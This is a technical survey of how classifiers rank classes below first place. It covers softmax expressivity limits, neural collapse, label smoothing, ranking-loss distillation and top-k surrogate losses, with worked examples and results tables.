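The limit can also prevent a class from ever ranking first. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) gives an example with two features and no biases, in which three weight vectors form the corners of a triangle and a fourth lies inside it. The fourth class's logit is always a weighted average of the other three, so it can never be the highest or the lowest.

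A class that can never rank first can still rank second. With two features and no biases, a network can produce 12 orders of four classes. If the fourth class can never rank first, it can never rank last either, because negating both features reverses the order. Exactly 12 orders put it second or third, so the network can produce all of them. A ranking loss could therefore place this class second to any of the other three, but the network would still misclassify every image of it.

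Even when every class can come first, the weights can limit which classes come second. Suppose ten weight vectors form the corners of a regular ten-sided polygon, again with no biases. Every class can come first, but the second-ranked class is always one of the winner's two neighbours on the polygon, because the logits fall steadily along both sides from the highest corner to the lowest. The other seven classes can never come second to that winner. With other weights, a class may never come first or second. If five weight vectors form a regular pentagon and a sixth lies at its centre, at least two corners outscore the centre whatever the features are.

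Grivas and colleagues searched real models for classes that can never come first. For each word or word fragment, they looked for a feature vector that would give it the highest logit, first with a fast approximate search and, where that failed, with linear programming, which is exact. They found no such classes in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such classes, and all 13 came from one collection of 32 models. Nearly all the affected fragments were rare or garbled, so Grivas and colleagues expect little effect on translations.

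That is reassuring only about first place, because the polygon shows that a network can pass this test even when most pairs of first and second class are impossible. The same method could check a pair exactly, by requiring the first class to beat the second and the second to beat all the rest, but they did not do this.

### Near-ties after neural collapse

An image classifier with plenty of features can produce any order of the logits, but ordinary training drives the features to a point where many orders meet because several logits are tied.

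Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, discovered the collapse described in the first section. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of images per class, and kept training long after the training error had reached zero. They observed that each class converged, the classes became equally spaced, the weight vectors lined up with the class averages, and the network came to predict the class with the nearest average.

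Equal spacing and aligned weights together imply that the wrong classes' logits nearly tie. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is −1/3 for four classes. If a cat image has a cat logit of 3 and the biases are equal, its dog, truck and ship logits all approach −1. The cat average lies where the regions for all six orders beginning with cat meet. If the dog, truck and ship logits are actually −0.99, −1.01 and −1.00, dog beats ship for second place by only 0.01, while cat leads dog by 3.99.

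Such small residues are not necessarily noise. Yang and colleagues recovered hidden classes from them and found that the structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. They explain that the theory does not capture this structure because the usual proofs treat each image's features as free variables that don't depend on the image itself.

All this concerns training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network whose features collapsed on CIFAR-10 training images did not show the same collapse on test images. Yang and colleagues cite another group that did find collapse on test data, so the question is not settled. If test features spread out, the second-ranked class on a new image depends mainly on the direction in which the image's features differ from the class average, and that direction is hard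 to predict from a near-tie in training.

### What label smoothing does to the wrong classes

Label smoothing, a common addition to cross-entropy, pushes harder towards a tie among the wrong classes. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the true class and spreads it equally over all the classes, including the true one. With four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for a cat image is 0.925 for cat and 0.025 for each of the others.

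Label smoothing changes the slope of the loss for a wrong logit from $p_i$ to $p_i - 0.025$. With ordinary labels, the slopes approach zero as the probability of cat approaches 1, so the wrong logits can stay different from one another. With smoothing, the slopes reach zero only when each wrong class has a probability of 0.025, so all three wrong logits are equal there, at 3.61 below the cat logit.

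Müller and colleagues saw this effect in the features. Without smoothing, training images formed broad clusters, so two images of the same class could resemble other classes to very different degrees, while smoothing made the clusters tight and evenly spaced. In one example, a network trained on ordinary labels placed images along a continuous range between poodles and tench, a kind of fish, and smoothing "virtually erased" this information.

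They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits contained about which of 600 training images of airplanes and dogs the network had received. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing. With smoothing, it ended slightly above $\log 2$, the value it would have if the difference revealed only the image's class.

The lost information had been useful for training students. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error (0.91% against 0.74%). The teacher trained without smoothing was regularised with dropout instead, so smoothing was not the only difference between the two. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues again found that teachers trained with smoothing gave students no advantage over smoothing the students' own labels.

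*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) averaged the predicted probabilities over all images of each class and found that smoothed networks preserved the relations between classes, so "erased" is too strong for the class as a whole. Smoothing seems to remove mostly the differences between individual cat images and to leave more of the pattern they share. Müller and colleagues also noted that the tight clusters loosened on validation images, so their measurements on training images probably overstate how much is lost on new ones.

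Later work has clarified the mechanism. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that smoothing amounts to adding one term to cross-entropy:

$$\alpha\Big(s_y - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k s_k\Big)$$

This term pushes the true logit down and every wrong logit up by the same amount, so it does not itself reorder the wrong classes or bring them closer together. Cross-entropy levels the wrong logits by pushing the higher ones down harder. Smoothing keeps cross-entropy active by preventing the true class's probability from reaching 1.

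The term also lowers the true class's logit when the network is wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace $s_y$ with the highest logit, whichever class it belongs to. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their version reached 76.12% accuracy, compared with 75.91% for label smoothing and 74.21% with neither method. They report that it also restores variation within classes, which the network would need for its second choice to depend on the image. They did not measure which class came second.

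*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) treats the loss of information as compression and uses it to explain why smoothed networks perform worse when researchers reuse their features for other tasks. Uniform smoothing works against a ranking loss meant to control the second-ranked class, because the smoothed target ties all the incorrect classes for second place.

### One order per class or one per image

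How well a trained order holds on new inputs depends on whether the target order is the same for every image in a class or varies from image to image. For example, the target could put dog second for all cats, or it could put dog second for one cat photograph and truck second for another.

A fixed order is compatible with collapse. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) prove that the features of each class still converge to one point when each class has any fixed vector of target values, in a simplified model with free features, squared error and equally common classes. Replacing the features of all cat images with their average doesn't raise the error, because the images share a target, and it lowers the penalty on large features unless the features were already identical.

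The order of the classes, however, depends on the targets. If the target for cat images changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0) and the penalties are weak, the logits approach the new values and dog comes second by a clear gap. Training on a fixed order can therefore replace the near-tie for second place with a stable second choice.

If each class has one fixed order, the network has little to generalise beyond recognising the class. Once it recognises a new image as a cat, it knows enough to put dog second. When it mistakes a cat for a truck, it will probably produce the order for trucks, so second-place accuracy should roughly track first-place accuracy. A lookup table from the predicted class to its order would give the same list without any ranking loss. Training with the loss adds only its effect on the logits themselves, which matters for attacks and calibration.

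*Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) uses targets of this kind. It gives all images of a class the same soft label, which it builds from the network's predictions on correctly classified images and updates after each pass through the data.

If the order varies by image, the features must vary within a class, and Massion and colleagues' averaging argument no longer applies because the images have different targets. The network also has to learn which cats resemble dogs and which resemble trucks. Every cat image has the same target under a fixed order, but an order specific to one image may appear only once.

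In Yang and colleagues' merged-class experiment, the distinctions within a class carried over to test images. They also split each CIFAR-10 class into two at random. With enough training, the features of the training images formed 20 clusters, one for each half. No rule can predict which half a new image would belong to, so the network had memorised the split. When a ranking loss produces the intended order on training images, the network may have learned a pattern that carries over to new images, or it may have memorised the order. Only a count of second-ranked classes on held-out images can distinguish the two.

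### Do independently trained networks agree?

If the second-ranked class reflects something in the image, two networks trained separately should often rank the same class second. The best-known measurement of agreement covers only the top-ranked class. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that two networks trained in the same way on separate sets of CIFAR images agree on a test image about as often as each is correct.

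For two networks with 50% accuracy on ten classes, that means about 50% agreement. If their successes were independent and their errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would agree only 28% of the time. The extra agreement could arise because the networks make the same mistakes, which would suggest similar second choices, or only because they classify the same images correctly.

Nobody appears to have published how often two networks that differ only in their random starting points agree on the second-ranked class. Some studies compare class order between robust and standard networks, but those networks also differ in training method. A clean test would take two networks trained the same way, select the images that both classify correctly, and count how often their second-ranked classes match. With ten classes, nine remain after the correct one, so random second choices would match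 11% of the time. The earlier finding that teachers of different sizes largely agree on which wrong classes are close suggests a higher figure.

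## Where does the desired order come from, and how well can it be taught?

A ranking loss needs a target order of classes for every training image, but an ordinary dataset gives each image one label, which identifies only the top class. The rest of the order usually comes from several people's labels for the same image, from a tree of related classes, or from the logits of a teacher network. If an image is assembled from several photographs, the area each one covers determines the order. People's labels and teacher networks can give each image its own order, whereas a tree gives every cat photograph the same one.

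### Several human labels per image

The most direct way to find out which class should come second is to ask many people what an image shows and count their votes. This assumes that a classifier should give similar ranks to classes that people confuse, and that enough people disagree to determine which class comes second.

The second assumption often fails. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Peterson and colleagues collected, the most popular class gets 95.44% of the votes on average, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020). With about 51 votes per image, that leaves two or three votes for the other nine classes. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes a frog photograph on which two annotators disagreed with the rest, choosing horse or deer.

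Suppose that 96% of possible annotators would label an image cat, 3% dog and 1% truck. Dog is then the correct second class, but in a random sample of 51 annotators it gets more votes than truck only 63% of the time. The two tie 25% of the time, and truck gets more votes 12% of the time. A ranking loss that uses only the order treats a one-vote lead the same as a large one, whereas cross-entropy on the vote shares treats it as a small difference.

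Peterson and colleagues used the vote shares as training targets for eight kinds of network, training on 9,000 images at a time and testing on the remaining 1,000. Second-best accuracy was 5% higher than for networks trained on single labels, which is direct evidence that better targets improve the second choice on new inputs. The training loss was ordinary cross-entropy, so the result is not evidence for ranking losses.

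They also compared fine-tuning on each image's own votes with fine-tuning on the average votes for its class. One network's cross-entropy against held-out human votes was 0.35 with the image's own votes and 0.44 with class averages. For another network, the figures were 0.28 and 0.36. The networks had therefore learned something about individual images that carried over to new ones. But part of the improvement could come from recognising which images are ambiguous, without knowing which class should come second.

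Votes are also expensive. Peterson and colleagues paid each of 2,571 people $1.50 to label 200 images. At that rate, 50 votes for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would cost about $480,000, and people would have to choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten. People rarely mislabel sharp photographs of distinct objects, so a few votes per image give little information about the order of the other classes.

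Using a trained model to find the ambiguous images would be cheaper. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tried this on CIFAR-10 with confident learning, which uses predicted probabilities to find suspect labels. The errors this method found did not match the ones people recognised.

### A tree of classes

A taxonomy takes much less work, because one tree covers every image. Suppose a tree groups cat and dog under "animal" and truck and ship under "vehicle". The usual distance between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, which is 1 for cat and dog and 2 for cat and truck. The tree therefore puts dog second for every cat photograph and leaves truck and ship tied. In larger trees, there is often a tie for second place too, since a class with nine siblings has nine equally good second choices.

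Using a tree this way assumes that classes with similar meanings or shared ancestry also look alike. The network that gave "robin" and "stage" similar weights had learned a similarity that no sensible taxonomy would include.

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, proposed two losses that use a tree. The first keeps cross-entropy but replaces the single label with soft labels. If $C$ is the true class and $d$ is the ancestor's height divided by the height of the tree, the target probability for class $A$ is

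$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

With $\beta = 4$, the targets for a cat image are 0.853 for cat, 0.115 for dog and 0.016 each for truck and ship. A larger $\beta$ brings the target closer to a single label. Soft labels specify the probabilities as well as the order.

The second loss, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of cat into the probability of "animal" and the probability of cat given "animal". In the running example, with logits of cat 3, truck 2, dog 1 and ship 0, these are 0.731 and 0.881. The loss is a weighted sum of their negative logarithms, with weights that shrink with depth in the tree at a rate set by $\alpha$. Equal weights give ordinary cross-entropy, which doesn't change when dog and truck swap logits. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 0.61 and 0.37, and the swap lowers the loss from 0.237 to 0.192.

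Bertinetto and colleagues tested both losses on 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13 and on 1,010 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They measured the average distance between the true and predicted classes over mistakes alone, and the average distance from the true class to each of the $k$ highest-ranked classes. For $k = 1$, the second measure also includes correct predictions, which have a distance of zero.

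| Data and training | Top-1 error | Distance, mistakes only | Distance, top 1 | Distance, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 5.63 |
| ImageNet classes, soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 5.19 |
| ImageNet classes, hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 5.44 |
| Species, cross-entropy | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 | 1.91 |
| Species, soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.58 |
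| Species, soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54% | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.48 |

On the ImageNet classes, the average mistake became milder, but mistakes became so much more frequent that the average distance over all images rose from 2.20 to 2.47. The result for species with $\beta = 30$ is more encouraging, since accuracy stayed the same while the top five classes moved noticeably closer to the true one. A top-2 distance would have measured the second-ranked class more directly, but the study reports distances only for $k = 1$, 5 and 20.

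*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) found that with strong settings of both losses, the number of severe mistakes stayed about the same, and the networks improved their severity scores mostly by adding mild ones. *Hier-COS* was still pointing out this flaw in the measure in 2025. The 2021 paper also found that the losses did move related classes closer to the top, but only below first place. That is a fairly good result for anyone who mainly wants to control the second-ranked class.

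Their own method works without retraining the network. It uses the network's probabilities to compute each possible answer's expected distance from the true class, then ranks the classes from lowest to highest expected distance. In the running example, the expected distances are 0.625 for cat, 1.182 for dog, 1.494 for truck and 1.699 for ship. This moves dog from third place to second without changing any logit. Karthik and colleagues prove that the winner stays the same whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. They report large reductions in the average distance of the top $k$ classes with very little loss of accuracy. This is a hard baseline for a ranking loss to beat if only the ranked list matters.

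*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) also criticizes the top-1 distance, because it rewards networks mainly for making fewer mistakes. The paper recommends checking that the summed distance of all mistakes falls while accuracy holds steady. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its method combined with re-ranking reduced the sum by nearly 5%, compared with 2.17% for cross-entropy with re-ranking. On a fixed test set, this sum is the top-1 distance multiplied by the number of images, so only the accuracy condition addresses the criticism. Neither this paper, nor Karthik and colleagues, nor *H$^2$EDL* (2026) measured agreement on second place.

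Training on the tree may not be necessary. In *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*, Wu, Tygert and LeCun scored text classifiers by the probability they gave to each group on the path from the top of the tree to the correct class, with the weight halving at each level. They found that training with cross-entropy often improved this score nearly as much as training on the score directly. The table compares cross-entropy with the better of their two direct methods, which trains on the logarithm of the score. The scores in the table use only each classifier's chosen class, and higher is better.

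| Text data | Cross-entropy | Trained on the tree score |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| News articles, one training example per class | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| DBpedia | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| DBpedia fish, one training example per class | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Web directory, one training example per class | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Both clear gains occurred with only one training example per class. On the fish data, the gain came from choosing the right broad group, while accuracy on the exact class fell from 6.5% to 1.4%. Wu and colleagues suspect that plain gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions when it optimises the tree score. They used simple text classifiers and did not measure the second-ranked class, so their result may not carry over to image networks with a ranking loss. It does show that any such loss needs to be compared with a cross-entropy baseline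 on the same measure.

Bertinetto and colleagues also tried an arbitrary order by shuffling the classes in the tree. All the tree distances became much worse, even when measured on the shuffled tree. Part of the increase for mistakes is automatic, because the network still confuses classes that look alike and the shuffled tree places them far apart. This is a weaker explanation for the increase in the distance of the top 20 classes. Networks seem to have trouble learning an order that conflicts with appearance, but the experiment doesn't show how often they learned the intended second class on images they classified correctly.

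### A teacher network's logits

Ranking every class for every image with a teacher model takes almost no effort. Using its rankings assumes that it has learned the right similarities, and Peterson and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this. The teacher may also rank the wrong class first, so most methods need the true label too.

Plackett-Luce Distillation, the method of Bassam and colleagues, ranks the true class first and the other classes after it in the teacher's order. It then multiplies each term of the Plackett-Luce loss by the teacher's probability for the class at that position. If the teacher's logits are those of the running example and the photograph shows a cat, the target order is cat, truck, dog, ship, and the weights are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

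When the teacher is confidently wrong, the weights make early training strongly favour its mistake. Suppose the teacher gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.05 for cat, 0.03 for truck and 0.02 for ship. The target order correctly puts cat first and dog second, but the term for cat has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for dog. If the student starts with equal logits, the first step raises dog about 16 times as much as cat. The loss is still lowest when cat comes first, so cat would eventually overtake dog if the logits could move freely.

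Bassam and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained each student for 100 passes through the data in batches of 2,048 images, varying the images only by random crops and flips. They compared the method with standard distillation and with DIST, which makes the student's probabilities correlate with the teacher's. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a common image network, with the larger ResNet-152 as its teacher.

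| Training method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.35% | not reported |
| Label smoothing | 73.92% | not reported |
| Standard distillation | 76.80% | 93.16% |
| DIST | 76.60% | 93.30% |
| Plackett-Luce Distillation | 77.30% | 93.28% |
| The same loss with equal weights | 74.11% | 90.60% |

Across five pairs in which teacher and student came from the same family of networks, Plackett-Luce Distillation's top-1 accuracy was on average 0.42 points higher than DIST's and 1.04 points higher than standard distillation's. The gains over DIST ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 points. One small student gained 2.69 points over standard distillation, more than half of the total for all five pairs, and the other four gained an average of 0.63. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

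The gains averaged 0.48 and 1.09 points across five teachers with ResNet-50 as the student. The advantage also lasted in a longer run of 300 passes, where one student reached 76.94%, compared with 76.56% for DIST and 76.14% for standard distillation.

The student's accuracy depends on how much weight the lower places get. Dividing the teacher's logits by 4 before computing the weights, which shifts weight down the order, reduced accuracy from 77.30% to 75.22%. Dividing by 0.5, which makes the weights sharper, reduced it to 76.06%. A moderate amount of training on the order seems to help the student, while treating all places alike removes most of the benefit.

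Guan and colleagues add their Kendall's tau loss to existing distillation methods. Before computing it, they subtract the mean from each set of logits and divide by the standard deviation, so doubling every student logit no longer lowers this loss. On CIFAR-100, adding it to standard distillation raised one student's accuracy from 73.33% to 74.74% and another's from 67.35% to 70.45%. They report an average improvement of 1.83%, but the nine pairs in their main tables average 1.26 points. With a stronger baseline method, the gains were only 0.17 to 0.73 points. On ImageNet, adding the loss to standard distillation improved one student by 1.04 points, and adding it to two more recent methods gave gains of 0.36 and 0.10 points.

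Two of their comparisons help separate the effect of order from that of values. In the first, the ranking loss alone beat probability matching alone for all five teacher-student pairs, by 0.81 points on average, and combining the two added another 0.41. In the second, they replaced the teacher's smoothed logit differences with plain signs, which keep only the teacher's order. The average gain over standard distillation fell only slightly, from 1.46 to 1.37 points, when teacher and student had similar designs, but it fell from 0.76 to 0.31 when their designs differed. The order alone can provide much of the benefit, but the size of the teacher's preferences sometimes matters too.

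### Disturbing the lower ranks

If a student learns from the probabilities of the classes below first place, corrupting those probabilities should hurt it. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) do this in *ADS-C* to stop people from copying a commercial classifier by training a student on its answers. They use a small stand-in student to help estimate, for each image, which classes would harm a copy if they received more probability. They then raise the probabilities of those classes, but limit the change so that the original top class always stays first.

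At the strongest setting, the copies' accuracy fell by 17.4 points on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The original classifier's accuracy did not change. Bad information about the lower ranks was much worse than none on CIFAR-100, where the copy reached 29.95%, compared with 47.01% for a copy trained with only the winning class for each image.

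The method changes the probabilities as well as the class order, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. At the strongest setting, the limit on the change applies to roughly 80% or more of the CIFAR images. For those images, the most probable class ends up at most about 5% more probable than the second. A near-tie between the right class and a wrong one is a problem for the student even if the rest of the order is intact. Shuffling the same small probabilities among the wrong classes would be a better test. Ullah and Khojasteh found that agreement between the student's and teacher's first choices fell from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100, but they did not report agreement on second choices.

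Students trained on the undisturbed teachers' full probabilities were about as accurate as students trained on the winning class alone (47.34% against 47.01% on CIFAR-100, and 81.44% against 81.55% on CIFAR-10). The teachers were so confident that, for the median CIFAR-100 image, the wrong classes together had a probability of only about 0.006. Dividing the teacher's logits by 4 raised the CIFAR-100 student's accuracy by 4.7 points without changing the class order for any image. When a student learns by matching probabilities, the order of the wrong classes has little effect if their probabilities are tiny.

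A ranking loss can avoid this problem because the sign of a difference doesn't depend on its size. But Plackett-Luce Distillation reintroduces the problem through its weights. With a teacher like the CIFAR-100 one, the weight on second place would be at most about 0.006 for a typical image that the teacher classifies correctly.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the second-ranked class

A gain in top-1 accuracy does not show that the student has learned the teacher's order, since swapping the second and third classes on every correctly classified image would leave accuracy unchanged. A student could also learn every intended second class without any gain in accuracy.

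In some experiments, a loss helped even though it didn't specify which class should come second. In Bassam and colleagues' comparison, label smoothing beat cross-entropy by 2.57 points, although its target ties all 999 wrong classes for second place. Guan and colleagues applied their loss to only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked 10%, 30% or 50% of the classes. Using the lowest-ranked classes helped about as much as using the highest-ranked, and in one of four teacher–student pairs it sometimes helped more. A loss on the bottom ten of 100 classes doesn't specify which class should come second, so the gain must come from something else, perhaps better features or easier optimization.

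Top-5 accuracy doesn't answer the question either. Plackett-Luce Distillation beat DIST by 0.70 points in top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50 but trailed it by 0.02 points in top-5. Guan and colleagues plot the alignment between the teacher's and student's orders. It improves most visibly among the low-probability classes, so the plot is little help in judging second place.

The missing measurement is how often the student's second-ranked class matches the target on held-out images that the student classifies correctly. The same measurement for a student trained with cross-entropy would show how much of the agreement arises without a ranking loss. Bassam and colleagues and Guan and colleagues had the teacher and student logits needed to measure this, but they reported accuracy instead.

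## Does aiming for the top two cost accuracy in first place?

"Aiming for the top two" can mean ranking the true class first or second, or ranking a chosen wrong class second when the true class comes first. Top-k losses help only with ranking the true class, because swapping the logits of two wrong classes doesn't change the loss. None of the experiments below measured how often an intended wrong class came second.

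### Losses for top-k accuracy

In the earlier example, the logits are cat 3, truck 2, dog 1 and ship 0. If the photograph shows a truck, the prediction is wrong but counts as a top-2 success. The cross-entropy loss is still 1.440, and it would rise to about 8 if the cat logit were 10, even though truck would still be second. Top-k losses are meant to reduce this penalty.

The simplest one requires the true class to beat the $k$-th highest wrong class by at least 1, and it ignores the wrong classes above that:

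$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + s^{\text{wrong}}_{[k]} - s_y\big)$$

This top-k hinge loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck even in a linear classifier. Lapin, Hein and Schiele, in *Loss Functions for Top-k Error*, therefore studied convex versions that average over the $k$ largest violations. Let $z_j = s_j - s_y + 1$ for each wrong class and 0 for the true one. One version is then

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{[j]}\Big)$$

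and the other sets negative terms to zero before averaging. Convexity has a price here, because such losses must give the highest wrong logit at least as much weight as any other, and that is the one a top-k loss should ignore. Lapin and colleagues also proposed a truncated entropy loss, which gives up convexity and drops the $k-1$ highest wrong logits from the sum inside cross-entropy.

Hinge losses train deep networks poorly. The simple top-k hinge gives a nonzero slope to at most two logits per image, so the other classes learn nothing from it. Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar (2018), in *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification*, replaced the maximum with a smooth sum over every possible set $A$ of $k$ classes. With $\bar s_A$ for the average logit in a set, their loss is

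$$L = \tau\log\sum_{A} e^{([y \notin A] + \bar s_A)/\tau} - \tau\log\sum_{A \ni y} e^{\bar s_A/\tau}$$

where $[y \notin A]$ is 1 if the set leaves out the true class and 0 otherwise. ImageNet has about 8 trillion sets of five classes, but Berrada and colleagues found an algorithm whose cost grows only with $k$ times the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01 or more trained well, while smaller values did not.

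Petersen and colleagues mix several values of $k$. They use differentiable sorting to estimate $P_{m,y}$, the probability that the true class is in place $m$, and choose a weight $w_k$ for each top-k measure:

$$L = -\log\sum_k w_k\,(P_{1,y} + \dots + P_{k,y})$$

The table shows all of these losses applied to the example with $k = 2$. The mixed loss uses SoftSort and weights top-1 and top-2 success equally.

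| Loss | If the label is cat | Truck | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.440 | 1.440 | 2.440 |
| Top-2 hinge | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Averaged top-2 hinge (both versions) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Truncated top-2 entropy | 0.170 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| Smooth top-2, $\tau = 1$ | 0.693 | 1.063 | 1.589 |
| Mixed top-1 and top-2 | 0.298 | 0.685 | 1.685 |

### What a loss must preserve

Yang and Koyejo (2019), in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, worked out when minimising a loss gives the best possible top-k accuracy. Their condition compares the logits $s$ with the true label probabilities $\eta$. Logits are "top-k preserving" if, for every class $m$,

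$$\eta_m > \eta_{[k+1]} \Rightarrow s_m > s_{[k+1]} \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_m < \eta_{[k]} \Rightarrow s_m < s_{[k]}$$

A loss can be optimal for top-2 accuracy and still allow poor top-1 accuracy. People label the blurred images from the first section cat 60% of the time, dog 30%, truck 8% and ship 2%. To maximize top-2 accuracy, a classifier must give both cat and dog higher logits than truck and ship. The logits dog 3, cat 2, truck 1 and ship 0 do this and reach the maximum of 90%. But their top-1 accuracy is 30% because dog ranks first, while ranking cat first would give 60%.

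A loss is top-k calibrated if its expected value can't get arbitrarily close to its minimum when the k highest logits don't match the k most probable classes. Yang and Koyejo prove that a nonnegative calibrated loss is also consistent, meaning that as the expected loss approaches its minimum, so does top-k error. Cross-entropy is calibrated for every $k$ because its minimiser reproduces the true probabilities. The simple top-k hinge and both of Lapin and colleagues' averaged hinges are not calibrated.

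The simple hinge loss can be lower when second place is tied than when the top two classes are correct. Suppose the label probabilities are cat 0.40, dog 0.25, truck 0.20 and ship 0.15. Logits of 1, 1, 0 and 0 put the right pair on top and have an expected top-2 hinge loss of 0.70. Logits of 1, 0, 0 and 0 tie dog, truck and ship for second place but have an expected loss of 0.60. This happens whenever the $k$-th class is less likely than all the lower classes combined. (The paper's abridged theorem reverses this condition, but the surrounding text and the experiment agree with the calculation.) The averaged hinges fail when the classes below the top $k$ have a combined probability above $k/(k+1)$, because making all logits equal then minimises the loss.

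Yang and Koyejo repaired the hinge by comparing the true class with the $(k+1)$-th highest logit overall:

$$L = \max(0,\; 1 + s_{[k+1]} - s_y)$$

In one test, a network received 68 identical inputs, ten labelled with each of two classes and eight with each of six others. The best possible top-2 accuracy is 29.4%, which the repaired loss reached in all 100 trials. The simple hinge averaged 26.7%, and the averaged hinges got about 25%, the same as picking two classes at random. A practical weakness of the repaired loss is that its gradient is zero when the true class is in place $k+1$. Both logits in the formula are then the true class's logit, so the loss is always 1.

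Ranking the most likely class first doesn't guarantee anything about which class comes second. Yang and Koyejo built a convex, differentiable loss that is calibrated for top-1 accuracy and minimised it for five classes with probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The most likely class came first, but the other four came out in reverse order, with the least likely class second. A loss that is calibrated for both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ rules this out because it has to put the second most likely class second, though that may not be the class the designer wants there.

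Calibration describes only what happens when the loss reaches its minimum. *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for cross-entropy that also applies before that point. If the model family can represent the best answer and cross-entropy is $\epsilon$ above its minimum, top-k error is at most about $k\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ above its own minimum. The bound is loose. When cross-entropy is 0.005 above its minimum, the bound guarantees only that top-2 error is within 20 percentage points of the best.

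They state similar bounds for other losses, including mean absolute error, which is one minus the true class's probability. The bound for mean absolute error can't hold beyond first place. On the blurred images, a network minimises this loss by giving cat nearly all the probability, regardless of which class it ranks second. If it ranks ship second, its top-2 accuracy is 62% instead of 90%.

More recent theory mostly adds to the list of top-$k$ consistent losses. *$\epsilon$-Softmax* (2025) modifies softmax to cope with wrong labels and proves that cross-entropy remains consistent for every $k$. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that no convex loss is calibrated for average precision or mean reciprocal rank, two measures of search quality. This does not limit ordinary classification, because each image has one label, so sorting the classes by their true probabilities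 maximises both measures.

### Why the two accuracies can conflict

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy gives the best top-1 and top-2 accuracy at once. A simple model can't always represent the true probabilities, so it has to fit some images worse to fit others better. In that case cross-entropy mostly favours first place, because its loss is large when the true class is a distant second.

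Sawada, Kaneko and Sagi (2020) isolated this effect with synthetic data in *Trade-offs in Top-k Classification Accuracies on Losses for Deep Learning*. They placed six classes 60 degrees apart around a circle and trained a model that computes the six logits directly from a point's two coordinates, without biases. They compared cross-entropy with a "grouping" loss, which treats the current top $k$ classes as one class by adding up their probabilities. In the running example, the top-2 grouping loss is 0.127 whether the label is cat or truck. Because the grouping is nearly random early in training, they also tried a "transition" loss, which starts close to cross-entropy and shifts towards grouping as the network becomes more confident.

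When each class formed a single cluster, cross-entropy was about as good as any loss in both top-1 and top-2 accuracy, even when the classes overlapped heavily. Sawada and colleagues then gave each class a second, smaller cluster some distance around the circle. Once that distance reached 60 degrees, cross-entropy had the best top-1 accuracy but fell behind other losses in top-2 accuracy.

This happens because, in a model this simple, the directions in which a class ranks first form one unbroken arc. If a class has clusters at 0 and 90 degrees, it can't rank first at both without also ranking first at 60 degrees, where the next class has its main cluster. Cross-entropy covered the main cluster but missed part of the smaller one. The top-2 losses covered both by ranking the class second in some areas.

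Adding a hidden layer removed the conflict when the layer had eight or more units. Cross-entropy then had the best top-1 and top-2 accuracy. With two or four units, it still trailed in top-2 accuracy.

Lapin and colleagues had found a more extreme case using linear classifiers on three classes arranged on a circle. A smoothed top-1 hinge loss gave 65.7% top-1 and 81.3% top-2 accuracy, while the truncated top-2 entropy gave 29.4% and 96.1%. The top-2 classifier ranked the true class second on two thirds of the test points, and its top-1 accuracy was lower than random guessing would give.

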